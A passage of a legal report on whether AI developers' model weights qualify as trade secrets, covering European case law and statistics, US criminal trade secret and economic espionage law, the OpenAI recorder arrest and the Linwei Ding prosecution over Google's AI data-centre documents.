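German courts add that an owner need not spend more on protection than the secret is worth. This limit resembles Posner's weighing of cost against benefit in *Rockwell* but excuses fewer precautions. In the earlier invented example, Posner's approach excused the owner of a $50 million secret from a precaution costing $2 million a year. The German limit alone would not, because $2 million is far below $50 million. For weights that cost hundreds of millions to develop, it would excuse almost no precautions, though a judge could still excuse an unreasonable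 expense under the Düsseldorf factors.

### The packaging company's emails

The most instructive German case reached the Federal Labour Court (BAG) in 2024. The claimant makes filling machines for food and drink and about 34 billion packaging sleeves a year. In 2015 one of its technology managers used a pseudonym to email the shareholders of a potential competitor. He attached performance data for the company's machines and exact dimensions and tolerances for its sleeves. The company found out in October 2018, when he was already working for one of its main customers.

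The company asked for an order forbidding him from passing on the data, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. It lost in three courts. In BAG's *Geschäftsgeheimnisse* (2024), the judges were willing to assume that the emails had broken the law in force in 2015. But an order about future conduct also had to satisfy the new Act, and under that Act the data were not a trade secret.

The company said it gave the data only to people who needed them, told staff that the information was valuable and confidential, controlled entry to its site and had appropriate IT security. The lower court found this was not enough, given the value the company itself claimed for the data. The employment contracts did not bind staff to secrecy about any specific information, and the company had no system of checks. It described its IT security only in general terms, so the court could not assess it.

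Whether steps were reasonable is a question of fact in Germany too, so the BAG checked only for legal errors, and the company's appeal did not challenge this part of the judgment. The BAG therefore did not hold that access limits and site security are inadequate in general. The decision does show that the owner must explain precisely what it did and why that was reasonable for the particular secret.

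The company then relied on the manager's employment contract, which obliged him to keep quiet about all trade secrets and "all other" matters he learned of at work, with no time limit. The court held that this catch-all clause was void. After a job ends, an employer can at most require silence about specific, identified trade secrets. A broader duty restricts the employee's freedom of occupation too much and conflicts with the separate German rules on agreements not to compete. The clause was therefore too broad to enforce, as well as too vague to count as a proper secrecy measure.

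A developer can easily fix this by naming model weights in its contracts. The BAG also noted that a former employee may generally use what he remembers, including trade secrets, in a new job unless he has agreed not to compete. This might well protect an engineer who remembers how the developer trained its model, but it does not help one who copies the weights, because nobody can memorise several billion numbers.

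German courts have been open to protecting some digital secrets. In *Verletzung eines Geschäftsgeheimnisses durch Weitergabe eines Passworts zum Datenbankzugang* (2024), a case in which someone had passed on a password, the regional court LG Nürnberg-Fürth held that a database can be a trade secret even if its owner sells access to it. An AI developer has a stronger argument, because its customers never see the weights.

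### Stricter and more lenient courts elsewhere

Courts in several other countries, like those in Germany, dislike blanket secrecy. Estonia's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of former employees in 2020, partly because their employer had declared all company information confidential without specifying what was a trade secret. Hungary's Supreme Court refused to protect information that a subcontractor's agreement described only in abstract terms. EUIPO regards this demand for precision as one of the most important trends since the Directive.

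Bulgaria's competition authority, which handles many of the country's trade secret disputes, applied a stricter test in a 2018 case. It required the owner to identify the specific secret in advance and to restrict access to it. It also decided that confidentiality agreements had to be drafted for the particular employee to count as an appropriate measure. An AI company that gave engineers and catering staff the same contract would probably fail that test.

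Lamplmayr (2025), in *Was sind angemessene Geheimhaltungsmaßnahmen zum Schutz eines Geschäftsgeheimnisses*, explains that the Austrian Supreme Court also does not accept confidentiality clauses alone and expects a company to have a plan for departing staff. This is sensible in a field where engineers often move between rival labs. Closing a leaver's accounts on the last day takes little effort, and checking what that person downloaded in their final month does not take much more.

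A court in Antwerp was more generous in 2019. It found that an outside consultant who had signed no express promise of secrecy still owed the company an implied duty of good faith because of their relationship. Birch could cite this ruling if a contractor took its weights, but relying on it would be unwise because it came from a lower court and depended heavily on that relationship.

Italy produced 151 of the 695 proceedings that the EUIPO collected, more than any other country. The Italian Supreme Court requires the owner to make people with access aware that the information is secret. Some Italian courts also look at how hard the thief had to work, and in 2017 a Bologna court accepted measures that would have taken extraordinary effort to overcome. This approach could help a developer that lost its weights to a very skilled hacker, because the difficulty of the attack becomes evidence of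 good security.

In another ruling that year, the same Bologna court treated a company's later security upgrade as a sign that its earlier measures had been deficient. The company had introduced a truly sophisticated system only after the defendant obtained its documents. This seems a poor inference, because any sensible company improves its security after a theft. An AI developer should be able to protect its next model without hurting its lawsuit over the last one. Both Bologna rulings came before Italy adopted the Directive, so they may carry less weight now.

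Even within one country, judges have disagreed about whether usernames and passwords are enough. EUIPO takes this as proof that the answer depends on circumstances, which is probably right, though inconsistent judging could also explain the disagreement. The study adds that owners' technical measures must improve at least as fast as the technology of hackers and industrial spies. If courts took this literally, hardly any developer could keep up with a well-funded foreign intelligence service. But the remark is the study's own commentary, and the Düsseldorf court's rejection of "extreme security" suggests that judges would expect less.

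### What the European figures show

The EUIPO researchers collected judgments published between January 2017 and October 2022 in all 27 member states. These judgments covered 695 proceedings from about 586 separate cases. Where a court decided whether the defendant had infringed a trade secret, the owner won 27 per cent of the time.

Defendants who argued that the owner had not taken reasonable steps succeeded in 59 per cent of instances, and about 23 per cent of all infringement claims failed for this reason. Of the defences the researchers classified, only the argument that the information was generally known came up more often.

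Owners' success rates varied widely by country: 30 per cent in Belgium, 24 per cent in France, 14 per cent in Poland and 7 per cent in Bulgaria. In Bulgaria, the argument about reasonable steps succeeded 94 per cent of the time, but the sample had only 36 proceedings, most of them before the competition authorities, so the results may reflect the habits of a few officials.

American owners seem to do better. Where courts in the O'Melveny & Myers sample gave a clear answer on reasonable steps, owners won on the issue about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent when European defendants raised it. But the two samples are not really comparable. The American sample ended in 2008 and used a generous definition of success. The European sample covers the years when states were still adopting the Directive, and it misses many lower court judgments. It includes only 39 German proceedings,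 while Germany's share of the EU economy would suggest 174.

The two samples also contain few cases that resemble a foreign hacker stealing weights. Former employees made up 38 per cent of European defendants. Another 30 per cent of the relationships between owner and defendant involved no known contract, but many of those defendants were probably companies founded by former employees. Everyone involved was in the same country in 86 per cent of the proceedings where the researchers could determine this.

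### No ruling from Luxembourg, and a late evaluation

National courts can ask the EU's Court of Justice what a directive means, and its answer binds courts throughout the EU. The Court does not appear to have interpreted "reasonable steps". EUIPO noted in 2023 that the Court had not yet had the chance to clarify key provisions of the Directive, and none of the cases in Dubey's 2026 survey settles what "reasonable steps" means.

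Those cases concern when others may see confidential information, so they don't help a developer decide how well to guard its weights. In *Antea Polska* (2022), the Court held that public authorities may sometimes keep a bidder's information confidential even if it is not a trade secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet* (2025), a credit-scoring company had refused to explain its algorithm to a person it had scored. The Court held that the company must show the material it claims is secret to a regulator or court, which then weighs secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

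A ruling would probably help only a little. The Court could say which factors matter and whether a national rule like Bulgaria's is too strict, but national judges would still have to apply those factors to a particular company's servers and contracts.

The lack of guidance worries companies. According to CMS's *European Commission publishes report on the legal protection of trade secrets*, a 2022 study for the Commission found that "reasonable steps" remained unclear because there was little European case law. The study suggested looking to countries with similar laws, such as the United States, and recommended official guidelines.

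Article 18(3) of the Directive required the Commission to evaluate the law's impact and report to the European Parliament and the Council by 9 June 2026. There was no sign of a published evaluation by early December. Dubey's thesis, which appeared in August, still treats the evaluation as forthcoming.

The Commission was also late with an earlier stage, an intermediate report due by June 2022. It commissioned the supporting study only in June 2024, according to ECTA's *Survey on the Application of the Trade Secrets Directive* (2024), a notice from an association of intellectual property practitioners. Researchers were still collecting answers that autumn. Dubey writes that the Commission has produced the report but does not describe any findings on security. The report probably contains little about securing servers, because the Directive required the Commission to concentrate on innovation,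 employees' freedom to change jobs and freedom of expression.

### One set of weights in Virginia and Frankfurt

Suppose Alder keeps copies of the same weights in data centres in Virginia and Frankfurt. The copies count as one secret, because US and European law both protect the information rather than a particular copy. If only the Virginia data centre is secure, a defendant in either country can argue that the weak security in Frankfurt shows Alder did not take reasonable steps to protect the secret.

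American and German courts apply much the same general standard. Neither requires perfect security, and both expect more protection for more valuable secrets. The biggest difference for Alder is how they treat confidentiality agreements. These agreements help owners a great deal in American courts, but a German court might give no weight to one that covered everything Alder's employees learned. Alder would then have to rely on its access controls.

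Those controls should be enough, or nearly enough. Alder can produce its access list and download logs, whereas the packaging company offered only general claims. European courts have so far held vague contracts and poor explanations against companies at least as readily as weak technology. For a company that already has decent security, meeting the European test therefore depends partly on writing clear contracts and explaining its controls well.

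Alder would need that paperwork early. In an American suit it could begin with a plausible complaint and build its case as the two sides exchanged evidence. In Germany it would have to set out its measures in detail, and there would be no jury. Alder would have to weigh this against the risk that a detailed description of its defences would help the next thief. Article 9 of the Directive lets courts restrict access to confidential material, but at least one person from each side and the lawyers must be able to see it. Alder would not need to hand over the weights to identify them. It could probably use a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters a single number.

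American law also offers a faster emergency remedy. In extraordinary circumstances, the DTSA lets a court order property seized without first hearing the defendant, to stop a secret from spreading. Dubey finds no direct equivalent in the Directive, which relies on more conventional interim orders. The difference could matter a lot if a departing engineer has the only stolen copy on a drive at home.

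Cross-border cases are harder in Europe than in the United States, where a single federal court could hear a dispute spread over several states. If an engineer copied the Frankfurt weights and gave them to a French company that sold the model's services in Spain and Italy, Alder could sue in France, where the company is based. It could also sue where the damage occurred, but each court might then deal only with the damage in its own country. It is also unclear which country's law would apply, because this depends on whether trade secret theft counts as an infringement of intellectual property, unfair competition or an ordinary civil wrong, and the Directive leaves that open.

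Dubey advises companies to meet the strictest national standard they might face. For Alder, this would mean contracts that name the weights and are written for the engineers who handle them, a procedure for people who leave, and records that can show a judge how the controls worked on the day of the theft. None of this is expensive for a frontier developer, and most of it would also help in an American court.

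## Trade secret theft and economic espionage as crimes

If someone copies a developer's weights in the United States, the developer can go to the FBI as well as to a civil court. Agents can search homes and run undercover operations. They can also quickly preserve digital evidence in more than 80 countries, according to the Department of Justice's guide for victims, *Reporting Intellectual Property Crime* (2018). A convicted thief can go to prison, which a civil court cannot order as a remedy for the theft.

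### The two crimes side by side

The EEA's two crimes cover the same acts: stealing a trade secret, copying or sending one without permission, and receiving or keeping one knowing it was stolen. They differ mainly in the intent they require and the maximum penalty, both set out in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage*.

| | Economic espionage, § 1831 | Trade secret theft, § 1832 |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | The thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, a body it controls or its agent | The thief intends an economic benefit for anyone other than the owner |
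| Harm to the owner | Not required | The thief intends or knows that the theft will injure the owner |
| Link to commerce | Not required | The secret relates to a product or service used, or intended for use, in interstate or foreign commerce |
| Prison | Up to 15 years | Up to 10 years |
| Fine for a person | Up to $5 million | Up to $250,000 |
| Fine for an organisation | Up to $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater | Up to $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater |

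A court can exceed these fines if twice the gain or loss from the crime is higher, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024). The court must also order the offender to compensate the victim. For model weights, the rule on organisations could produce very large fines, because a secret's value includes the research costs the organisation avoided by stealing it. A company that saved $500 million by stealing weights could face a fine of $1.5 billion.

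Under § 1831, the benefit to a foreign government can be strategic or tactical rather than financial, so prosecutors could use the statute against a spy who gave model weights to an army that had no plans to sell anything.

Section 1832 is narrower, and it might not cover an engineer who published a developer's weights because he thought everyone should have them. The Justice Department accepts in its manual that prosecutors can't use this section against a thief who didn't intend anyone to gain economically, as the Congressional Research Service points out. Prosecutors would probably reply that the engineer wanted other people to use the model, and that free use of an expensive model is an economic benefit. That argument seems reasonable, but a defence lawyer would contest it.

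The link to commerce used to be harder to establish. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer who had copied code from Goldman Sachs's internal trading system. § 1832 then covered only secrets related to products that a company sold or meant to sell, and the bank did not intend to sell its system. Later that year Congress rewrote the section to cover products and services that a company merely uses in commerce. This helps AI developers, because most sell access to a closed model, not the model itself.

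Both crimes require a trade secret, so prosecutors have to prove that the owner took reasonable measures to keep the information secret. They don't have to prove that the defendant knew what those measures were, but courts disagree about what else the defendant must have known. Some have required proof that the defendant knew the information had the general features of a trade secret, while the Sixth Circuit has held that knowing it was proprietary is enough. An engineer at a frontier lab would find it hard to deny knowing that the lab's weights are proprietary.

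### Boeing's unlocked documents

Dongfan "Greg" Chung was a space shuttle engineer for Boeing and for a company whose space division Boeing later bought. Chinese officials had been asking him for technical information since the 1980s. In September 2006, federal agents searched his home and found about 300,000 pages of company documents, most of them in binders underneath the house. He said he was planning to write a book. A judge, sitting without a jury, convicted him of economic espionage and other crimes and sentenced him to 15 years and 8 months in prison.

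Prosecutors identified only six of the documents as trade secrets. Two described a rocket, and on appeal Chung accepted that those were trade secrets. The other four concerned a new antenna for the shuttle, and in *United States v. Chung* (2011) the Ninth Circuit had to decide whether Boeing had done enough to keep them secret.

Boeing had not locked up any of the four documents. Guards checked employees' identification at the entrance, and the company reserved the right to search their belongings and cars. It trained employees not to share documents with outsiders and made them sign confidentiality agreements. It had marked two of the four as proprietary. The court held that these precautions were sufficient evidence of reasonable measures for all four, including the two unmarked ones.

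This is a low standard. Apart from the marking, Boeing used the same precautions for everything in the plant. Yet Opus, the fund administrator in the Illinois case, lost its civil claim partly because it treated its secrets no differently from its other information.

Chung's case is less helpful to a careless AI developer than it looks, though. An appeals court reviewing a conviction views the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution and asks whether any rational judge or jury could have convicted. The Ninth Circuit therefore decided only that the trial judge was entitled to find Boeing's measures reasonable, and another judge or jury could find similar measures inadequate. The documents were also far less valuable than frontier weights. Two of them listed the tasks and hours needed to install an antenna that NASA never put on the shuttle. A lawyer defending someone accused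 of stealing weights would argue that a file worth hundreds of millions of dollars needs more protection than a security guard at the entrance.

Boeing's security was good enough to support Chung's conviction, but it didn't stop him from storing company documents under his house. The FBI first suspected him while investigating another engineer.

Appeals courts have been similarly undemanding in other cases. In 2013 the Sixth Circuit heard the case of two visiting engineers who photographed tyre-making machines at a Goodyear factory in Topeka. Goodyear had a fence and a security checkpoint, and it required visitors to get permission in advance, sign confidentiality agreements and promise not to take pictures. The court held that a reasonable jury could find these measures sufficient. It added that a company doesn't have to keep its machines secret from the staff and suppliers who work with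 them. This helps a developer whose engineers need access to the weights.

The Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Liew* (2017) concerned DuPont's process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. The defendants argued that the technology had already been disclosed. The court held that prosecutors didn't have to prove that DuPont had never disclosed it, only that the company had taken reasonable measures to guard it. A developer with a small earlier leak could rely on this ruling, as long as the weights had not become generally known.

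Defendants often never challenge the victim's security, because most federal criminal cases end in a guilty plea. Peter Kim, an engineer at the chip company Broadcom, copied more than 500 files in the days before he left for a Chinese start-up. Prosecutors charged him with 18 counts of trade secret theft, and he pleaded guilty to three. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison* reports that he acknowledged that Broadcom had taken reasonable measures, including restricted document stores, confidentiality agreements and annual training. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury had to assess those measures, which hadn't prevented the copying.

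### Attempts that need no real secret

Prosecutors can avoid the question of the victim's security by charging a defendant with attempting or conspiring to steal a trade secret. Both are separate crimes with the same maximum penalties as the theft itself, and a prosecutor can prove either without showing that a trade secret existed.

The leading case on this is the Third Circuit's *United States of America v. Kai-lo Hsu* (1998). According to the indictment, a manager at Yuen Foong Paper, a Taiwanese company that wanted to move into biotechnology, asked an American technology broker in 1995 for information about making Taxol, a cancer drug. Bristol-Myers Squibb regarded the process as a highly valuable secret. The broker, an undercover FBI agent, eventually offered to introduce the company to a corrupt Bristol-Myers scientist, and the manager proposed to pay the scientist $400,000 in cash,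 stock and royalties.

In June 1997 the agent and the scientist met the company's representatives at a hotel in Philadelphia. The scientist, who was secretly helping the FBI, showed them documents stamped "CONFIDENTIAL". After he and the agent left the room, other agents came in and arrested Kai-Lo Hsu, the company's technical director, and Chester Ho, a professor who had come to assess the technology.

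Prosecutors charged the two men with attempting and conspiring to steal trade secrets, but not with completed theft. The men asked for unredacted copies of the documents, hoping to show that the documents contained no trade secrets. They argued that nobody can be guilty of attempting to steal a secret that doesn't exist.

The Third Circuit rejected this defence, which lawyers call legal impossibility. For an attempt, prosecutors must prove that the defendant wanted information he believed to be a trade secret, whether or not it was one, and took a substantial step towards getting it. The crime in a conspiracy is the agreement, once one of the conspirators has acted on it, so it doesn't matter whether the plan could have worked. The court also reasoned that if prosecutors had to prove that a real secret was involved, the FBI would have to show real secrets to suspected thieves in every undercover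 operation.

Other courts have agreed. According to the Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief in *Yang v. United States*, the Sixth Circuit followed *Hsu* in a case where the FBI used a patent application as bait. The court upheld the convictions although the defendants argued that the information in the application had become public in 1999. In the titanium dioxide case, the Ninth Circuit approved jury instructions on attempt and conspiracy that did not require an actual trade secret. The Ninth Circuit's view matters most to AI developers because that court covers California.

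The Seventh Circuit was less sure in 2002. It doubted that selling publicly known information could count as a substantial step towards trade secret theft just because the seller was "deluded" about what a trade secret is. It didn't have to decide the question, because the defendant had real trade secrets.

This could allow a prosecution over the weights of Birch, the company that left them in a shared folder with no confidentiality agreements. A charge of completed theft would probably fail because Birch took almost no measures to keep the weights secret. But if the engineer believed he was taking a trade secret, prosecutors could charge him with an attempt. The Seventh Circuit's doubt wouldn't help him much, since it concerned information that the public already knew, and Birch's weights, though badly guarded, were not yet public.

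Birch's poor security would still make the case harder. The engineer could say he never thought of the file as a secret, because 600 people had the link and nobody had marked the file or told him to keep it confidential. Prosecutors would then need other evidence of his state of mind, such as a false name on the account he copied the weights to, or a message boasting to his new employer. The defendants' state of mind was easier to prove in *Hsu* and *Yang*, because they were dealing with someone who offered to sell them another company's secrets. Neither case tested whether prosecutors can use an attempt charge to make up for an owner's carelessness.

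The gap also exists only in criminal law. Birch can't bring a civil claim under the DTSA for the attempted theft of something that was never a trade secret, so poor security could still leave it without damages or an injunction even if the engineer went to prison.

Prosecutors can also turn to laws that don't mention trade secrets. The Congressional Research Service lists computer fraud, wire fraud and the interstate transport of stolen property as common alternatives. Where a foreign government is involved, it also lists acting as an unregistered foreign agent, which was among Chung's convictions.

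### What the Justice Department asks victims

A company's security usually comes up long before a trial, when prosecutors decide whether to take the case. According to *Prosecution Guidelines*, a chapter in a treatise for lawyers, a victim must first establish that it took reasonable measures to keep the information confidential. The chapter also says that a large prosecutor's office is very unlikely to accept a case with a trivial loss, though the loss from stolen frontier weights would hardly be trivial.

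The Department of Justice includes a checklist for trade secret theft in its guide for victims. Many of the questions are about the victim's own precautions:

- How many employees had access, and did the company limit access to those with a need to know?
- Did employees and outside partners sign confidentiality agreements?
- Does the company have a written security policy, and how does it tell employees about it?
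- Did users have their own usernames and passwords, and was the information encrypted?
- Is the secret on a separate server, and is there a firewall?
- Can people connect remotely, and if so, do they use a virtual private network?
- Does the company forbid unapproved software and portable storage devices?
- Does it keep computer logs?
- Does it check the background of new employees, train staff regularly and hold exit interviews?

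The guide states that no law requires a company to take all or even most of these measures, but it recommends reading the checklist before anything goes wrong. This is probably the closest federal prosecutors come to telling companies how to guard their secrets.

Alder could answer yes to most of the questions, but Birch could answer yes to very few, and a busy prosecutor might well decline its case. Birch would also need to be careful about what it wrote, because the guide warns that even a victim's emails to investigators may have to be disclosed to the other side in later litigation. The defendant could then use an engineer's panicked message about the open folder as evidence.

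The checklist dates from 2018, and its questions would suit almost any company with a computer network. None of them covers whether one person can export a very large file alone or whether anyone would notice the transfer, so a developer could answer every question well and still lose its weights to a patient insider.

Prosecutors then have to decide whether the case is worth bringing. The Department of Justice's *Economic Espionage*, a section of its current manual for prosecutors, names five factors:

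- the scope of the crime, including any foreign government's involvement
- the economic injury to the owner
- the type of secret
- how effective a civil suit would be
- how much a prosecution would deter others

The theft of frontier weights would be a strong case on nearly all of these. A charge of economic espionage also needs approval from the head of the department's National Security Division. This step may lead some prosecutors to charge ordinary trade secret theft even when they suspect a foreign government was involved, though the manual contains no such recommendation.

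### Thieves abroad

Under 18 U.S.C. § 1837, prosecutors can charge either crime for conduct abroad if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or company, or if someone did something in the United States to further the crime.

The second condition can be easy to meet. *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024) was a civil suit over two-way radios, brought after engineers took Motorola's secrets from its office in Malaysia to Hytera, a Chinese competitor. The Seventh Circuit held that § 1837 also applies to civil claims under the DTSA. It treated Hytera's promotion of its radios at American trade shows as an act in the United States, which allowed Motorola to claim damages for sales in other countries.

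A foreign hacker who copied Alder's weights from its Virginia data centre would almost certainly fall within § 1837, because the copying would happen at least partly in the United States. If he stole a copy held in Frankfurt and never used an American machine, prosecutors would need another connection to the United States. Under the reasoning in *Motorola*, a company's offer of the stolen model to American customers might provide one.

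Even when they have jurisdiction, American courts can't start a criminal trial while the accused is abroad and has never appeared, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China or Russia. A government that sent the hackers would be especially unlikely to hand them over. LexBlog describes the case of Yao, whom prosecutors accused of taking an Illinois company's secrets to a Chinese one. He was on the FBI's "most wanted" list, and the authorities believed he was living in China.

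Prosecutors also have to prove who carried out the theft. When the hackers work for a state, the best evidence may come from intelligence agencies that don't want to reveal how they got it. An indictment can still be useful, because it names the hackers publicly and makes it risky for them to travel. The Department of Justice says it can also help a foreign prosecution and support sanctions or blacklisting. But when the thief works for a foreign intelligence service, good security at the developer does little to make a trial more likely, so the threat of losing a criminal case gives the developer very little reason to defend against that kind of thief.

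Cases against foreign companies can be difficult too. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its case against a group of related Chinese steel companies that it had accused of stealing DuPont's titanium dioxide secrets. The case was 15 years old and a few days into a trial due to last a month, according to Law360's *DOJ Drops Trade Secrets Case Against DuPont Rival Mid-Trial*. The defendants in *Liew*, whom prosecutors could bring before a court in California, had lost their appeal nine years earlier.

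### The recorder at OpenAI

In the most recent criminal case involving a frontier developer, prosecutors have so far not used trade secret law. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Security cameras had recorded him near the room on several days, and he had no authority to attend meetings there.

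Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. His trial will start on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January*). Prosecutors say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, but they have not charged him with espionage. They also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). The court has since released him on bond (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*).

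The interception charge is simpler to prove than either crime in the EEA. Prosecutors must show that somebody tried to record a private conversation, but not that the conversation contained a trade secret or that OpenAI took reasonable measures to protect one. This may matter because the recorder's contents are encrypted, and it could be hard to prove what it captured. If prosecutors added a charge of trade secret theft over the Dropbox files, OpenAI's security would become an issue, and the defence would surely ask why an employee could upload them.

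OpenAI has said it found no proof that Alfozan took source code or customer data, and prosecutors have not publicly accused him of taking weights. No publicly known American prosecution appears to have involved the theft of model weights. Even the case against Linwei Ding concerned the technology in Google's AI data centres, not a trained model.

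## The prosecution of Linwei Ding for taking Google's AI secrets

Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, copied more than 1,000 confidential files about Google's AI data centres and started an AI business in China while still working for Google as a software engineer. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The judge later threw out the espionage convictions, and both sides have appealed.

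The case matters to other AI developers because Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect the documents. They said the documents were therefore not trade secrets, and he could not have committed either crime by taking them. The case is a rare chance to see how a jury judges this argument when the victim is a frontier AI developer.

### The uploads and how Google found them

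Google hired Ding in 2019. He worked on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres, where thousands of specialised chips train AI models and serve them to users, and the job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading them to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued until 2 May 2023. He copied the contents of Google's files instead of transferring the files themselves, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

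By mid-June 2022, the head of Rongshu, a young Chinese AI company, had offered Ding the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and took part in meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023, he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to build software for training large models on clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company.

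In November 2023 Ding pitched Zhisuan to investors at a Beijing conference held by the start-up incubator MiraclePlus. A few days earlier he had agreed to give a company linked to MiraclePlus 7 per cent of Zhisuan in return for investment. That month he also sent a Zhisuan chat group a document that mentioned the team's experience with Google's platform and included the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

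The first upload Google noticed was a later one, on 2 December, when Ding sent more files to another personal account while in China. He told a company investigator on 8 December that he only wanted evidence of the work he had done and had no intention of leaving. He also signed a statement that he had permanently deleted any Google information he held. He did not mention the files he had uploaded in 2022 and early 2023. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned.

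Around 29 December, Google learned of Ding's presentation in Beijing. It suspended his network access, remotely locked his laptop and searched his activity history, and only then found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first one. Investigators also found camera footage of another employee scanning Ding's badge at the entrance to his building on 4, 6 and 8 December, when Ding was in China. The colleague said Ding had asked for this so that he would seem to be in the office. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

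### Chips, networks and software, but no weights

A grand jury first indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade secret theft, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. In February 2025 prosecutors obtained a superseding indictment that divided the secrets into seven categories and charged Ding with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each.

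Three of the categories concerned TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs itself. They covered the chips' internal specifications, the machines that hold them, and the software that makes large groups of them work together. Two more covered the machines and software that Google built around GPUs, AI chips it buys from another company. The remaining two concerned a custom network card, the SmartNIC, and its software.

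None of the categories included model weights. Someone with all the documents could not have run Gemini, Google's AI model. They would have learned how Google builds the machines that train such a model, but would still have had to obtain chips, assemble a data centre and train the model. A thief with the weights needs only enough hardware to run the finished model.

At trial, prosecutors said Ding could have used the documents to skip much of the design work on an AI supercomputer. A defence expert testified that nobody could replicate Google's technology from them and that they had minimal value to competitors, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. A developer suing over stolen weights would probably not face a dispute about their usefulness, because a copy works exactly as well as the original.

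News reports give different quantities because they count different things. The government said Ding transferred 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, as reported in Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. The government alleged that 105 of those documents contained trade secrets, and the trial was about those 105.

### Google's precautions and what they missed

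Prosecutors had to prove that Google took reasonable measures to keep the documents secret. They described those measures in seven paragraphs of the superseding indictment, and other parts show how each worked in practice.

| Google's precaution | What happened with Ding |
|---|---|
| Guards, cameras at most building entrances, badge readers at front doors and on some restricted floors | A colleague scanned his badge on three days while he was in China. Google found out about three weeks later. |
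| A data loss prevention system, which monitored and logged certain transfers | It did not lead Google to more than 1,000 files at the time. Google did detect the upload of 2 December 2023 within six days. |
| Identification of every device, and a second login check for every employee | Ding used his own account and his Google laptop, so these checks could not stop him. |
| Logs of network activity, which software and human analysts reviewed for signs of malicious behaviour | Nobody acted on the earlier uploads for 19 months. The logs then let Google reconstruct them. |
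| Automatic limits on network access for employees in China and certain other countries, and an instruction to report work abroad | He still uploaded files from Google's network while he was in China in December 2023. |
| Access to the seven categories only for employees whose jobs related to them | Ding's job did. His lawyers disputed that access was so narrow. |
| An employment agreement, a code of conduct and regular security training | He signed both documents in 2019 and took the files anyway. |

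This is a long list of safeguards compared with earlier cases. Boeing's unlocked antenna documents were protected by little more than guards, training and confidentiality agreements, and the Ninth Circuit accepted those measures as sufficient. Google could answer yes to most of the questions in the Justice Department's checklist for victims.

Yet most of these precautions could do little to stop a trusted employee. The device checks and the second login protect against strangers who steal a password. Google restricted access to relevant staff, but Ding was among them. The remaining precaution was monitoring, which missed the main theft while it was happening.

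Perhaps one of Google's monitoring tools should have exposed the badge trick. The system was supposed to generate an "Impossible Location Signal" and notify the security team if an employee's account connected from one place while his badge opened a door in another. The scans of Ding's badge in California should have triggered this alert if he used the network from China on the same days without hiding his location. The indictment mentions no such alert, and Google discovered the scans by watching video.

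Applying Judge Posner's approach in *Rockwell* means asking what better monitoring would have cost. Google already logged file transfers to outside storage, so it did not need new equipment to see that an engineer was repeatedly uploading files to a personal account. But 1,255 documents over almost a year averages fewer than four a day, and analysts who investigated every employee with a similar pattern would probably have spent most of their time on innocent people. Reasonable jurors could have disagreed about whether Google's monitoring was reasonable, which is a good reason to leave the question to a jury.

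### A secret open to 160,000 people

The trial opened on 12 January 2026 before Judge Vince Chhabria. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that defence lawyer Lora Krsulich told jurors that Ding might have been a bad employee but that this was not a crime. She argued that the 105 documents failed every part of the definition of a trade secret. She said that much of the technology was already public in Google's patents, and that the information was not valuable by itself because the value came from the billions of dollars Google had spent on infrastructure.

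The defence criticised Google's security on two main grounds. The first was that many of the documents were open to more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors, Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports. The second was that Google labelled its documents badly. Some of the 105 documents carried no confidentiality notice, while Google had marked other material "Confidential" for no good reason, including a picture of a cartoon. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) quotes the closing argument of Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, who told the jury, "No one seemed to know what the system was."

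The argument about access is the stronger of the two. It contradicts the indictment, in which prosecutors said Google restricted the seven categories to employees whose work related to them. Both sides could be partly right if Google restricted some of the documents and left others open. But if 160,000 people could read a technical document, Google could hardly claim that it limited access to those who needed it.

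Prosecutors could reply that wide access inside a company doesn't make information public. Rockwell's drawings circulated by the tens of thousands, and Posner still thought a jury should decide. Every Google employee had signed an agreement to hold confidential information "in strict confidence", so the employees among the 160,000 owed the company secrecy. The indictment describes no equivalent agreement for contractors, though Google very likely had one.

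The complaint about labels is weaker. Posner refused to penalize Rockwell for stamping too many drawings, and the Ninth Circuit accepted two unmarked documents in Boeing's case. Inconsistent labels still hurt a company in front of a jury, because they suggest that nobody there took the system seriously. Call One lost its civil case in Illinois after failing to label information as its own policy required.

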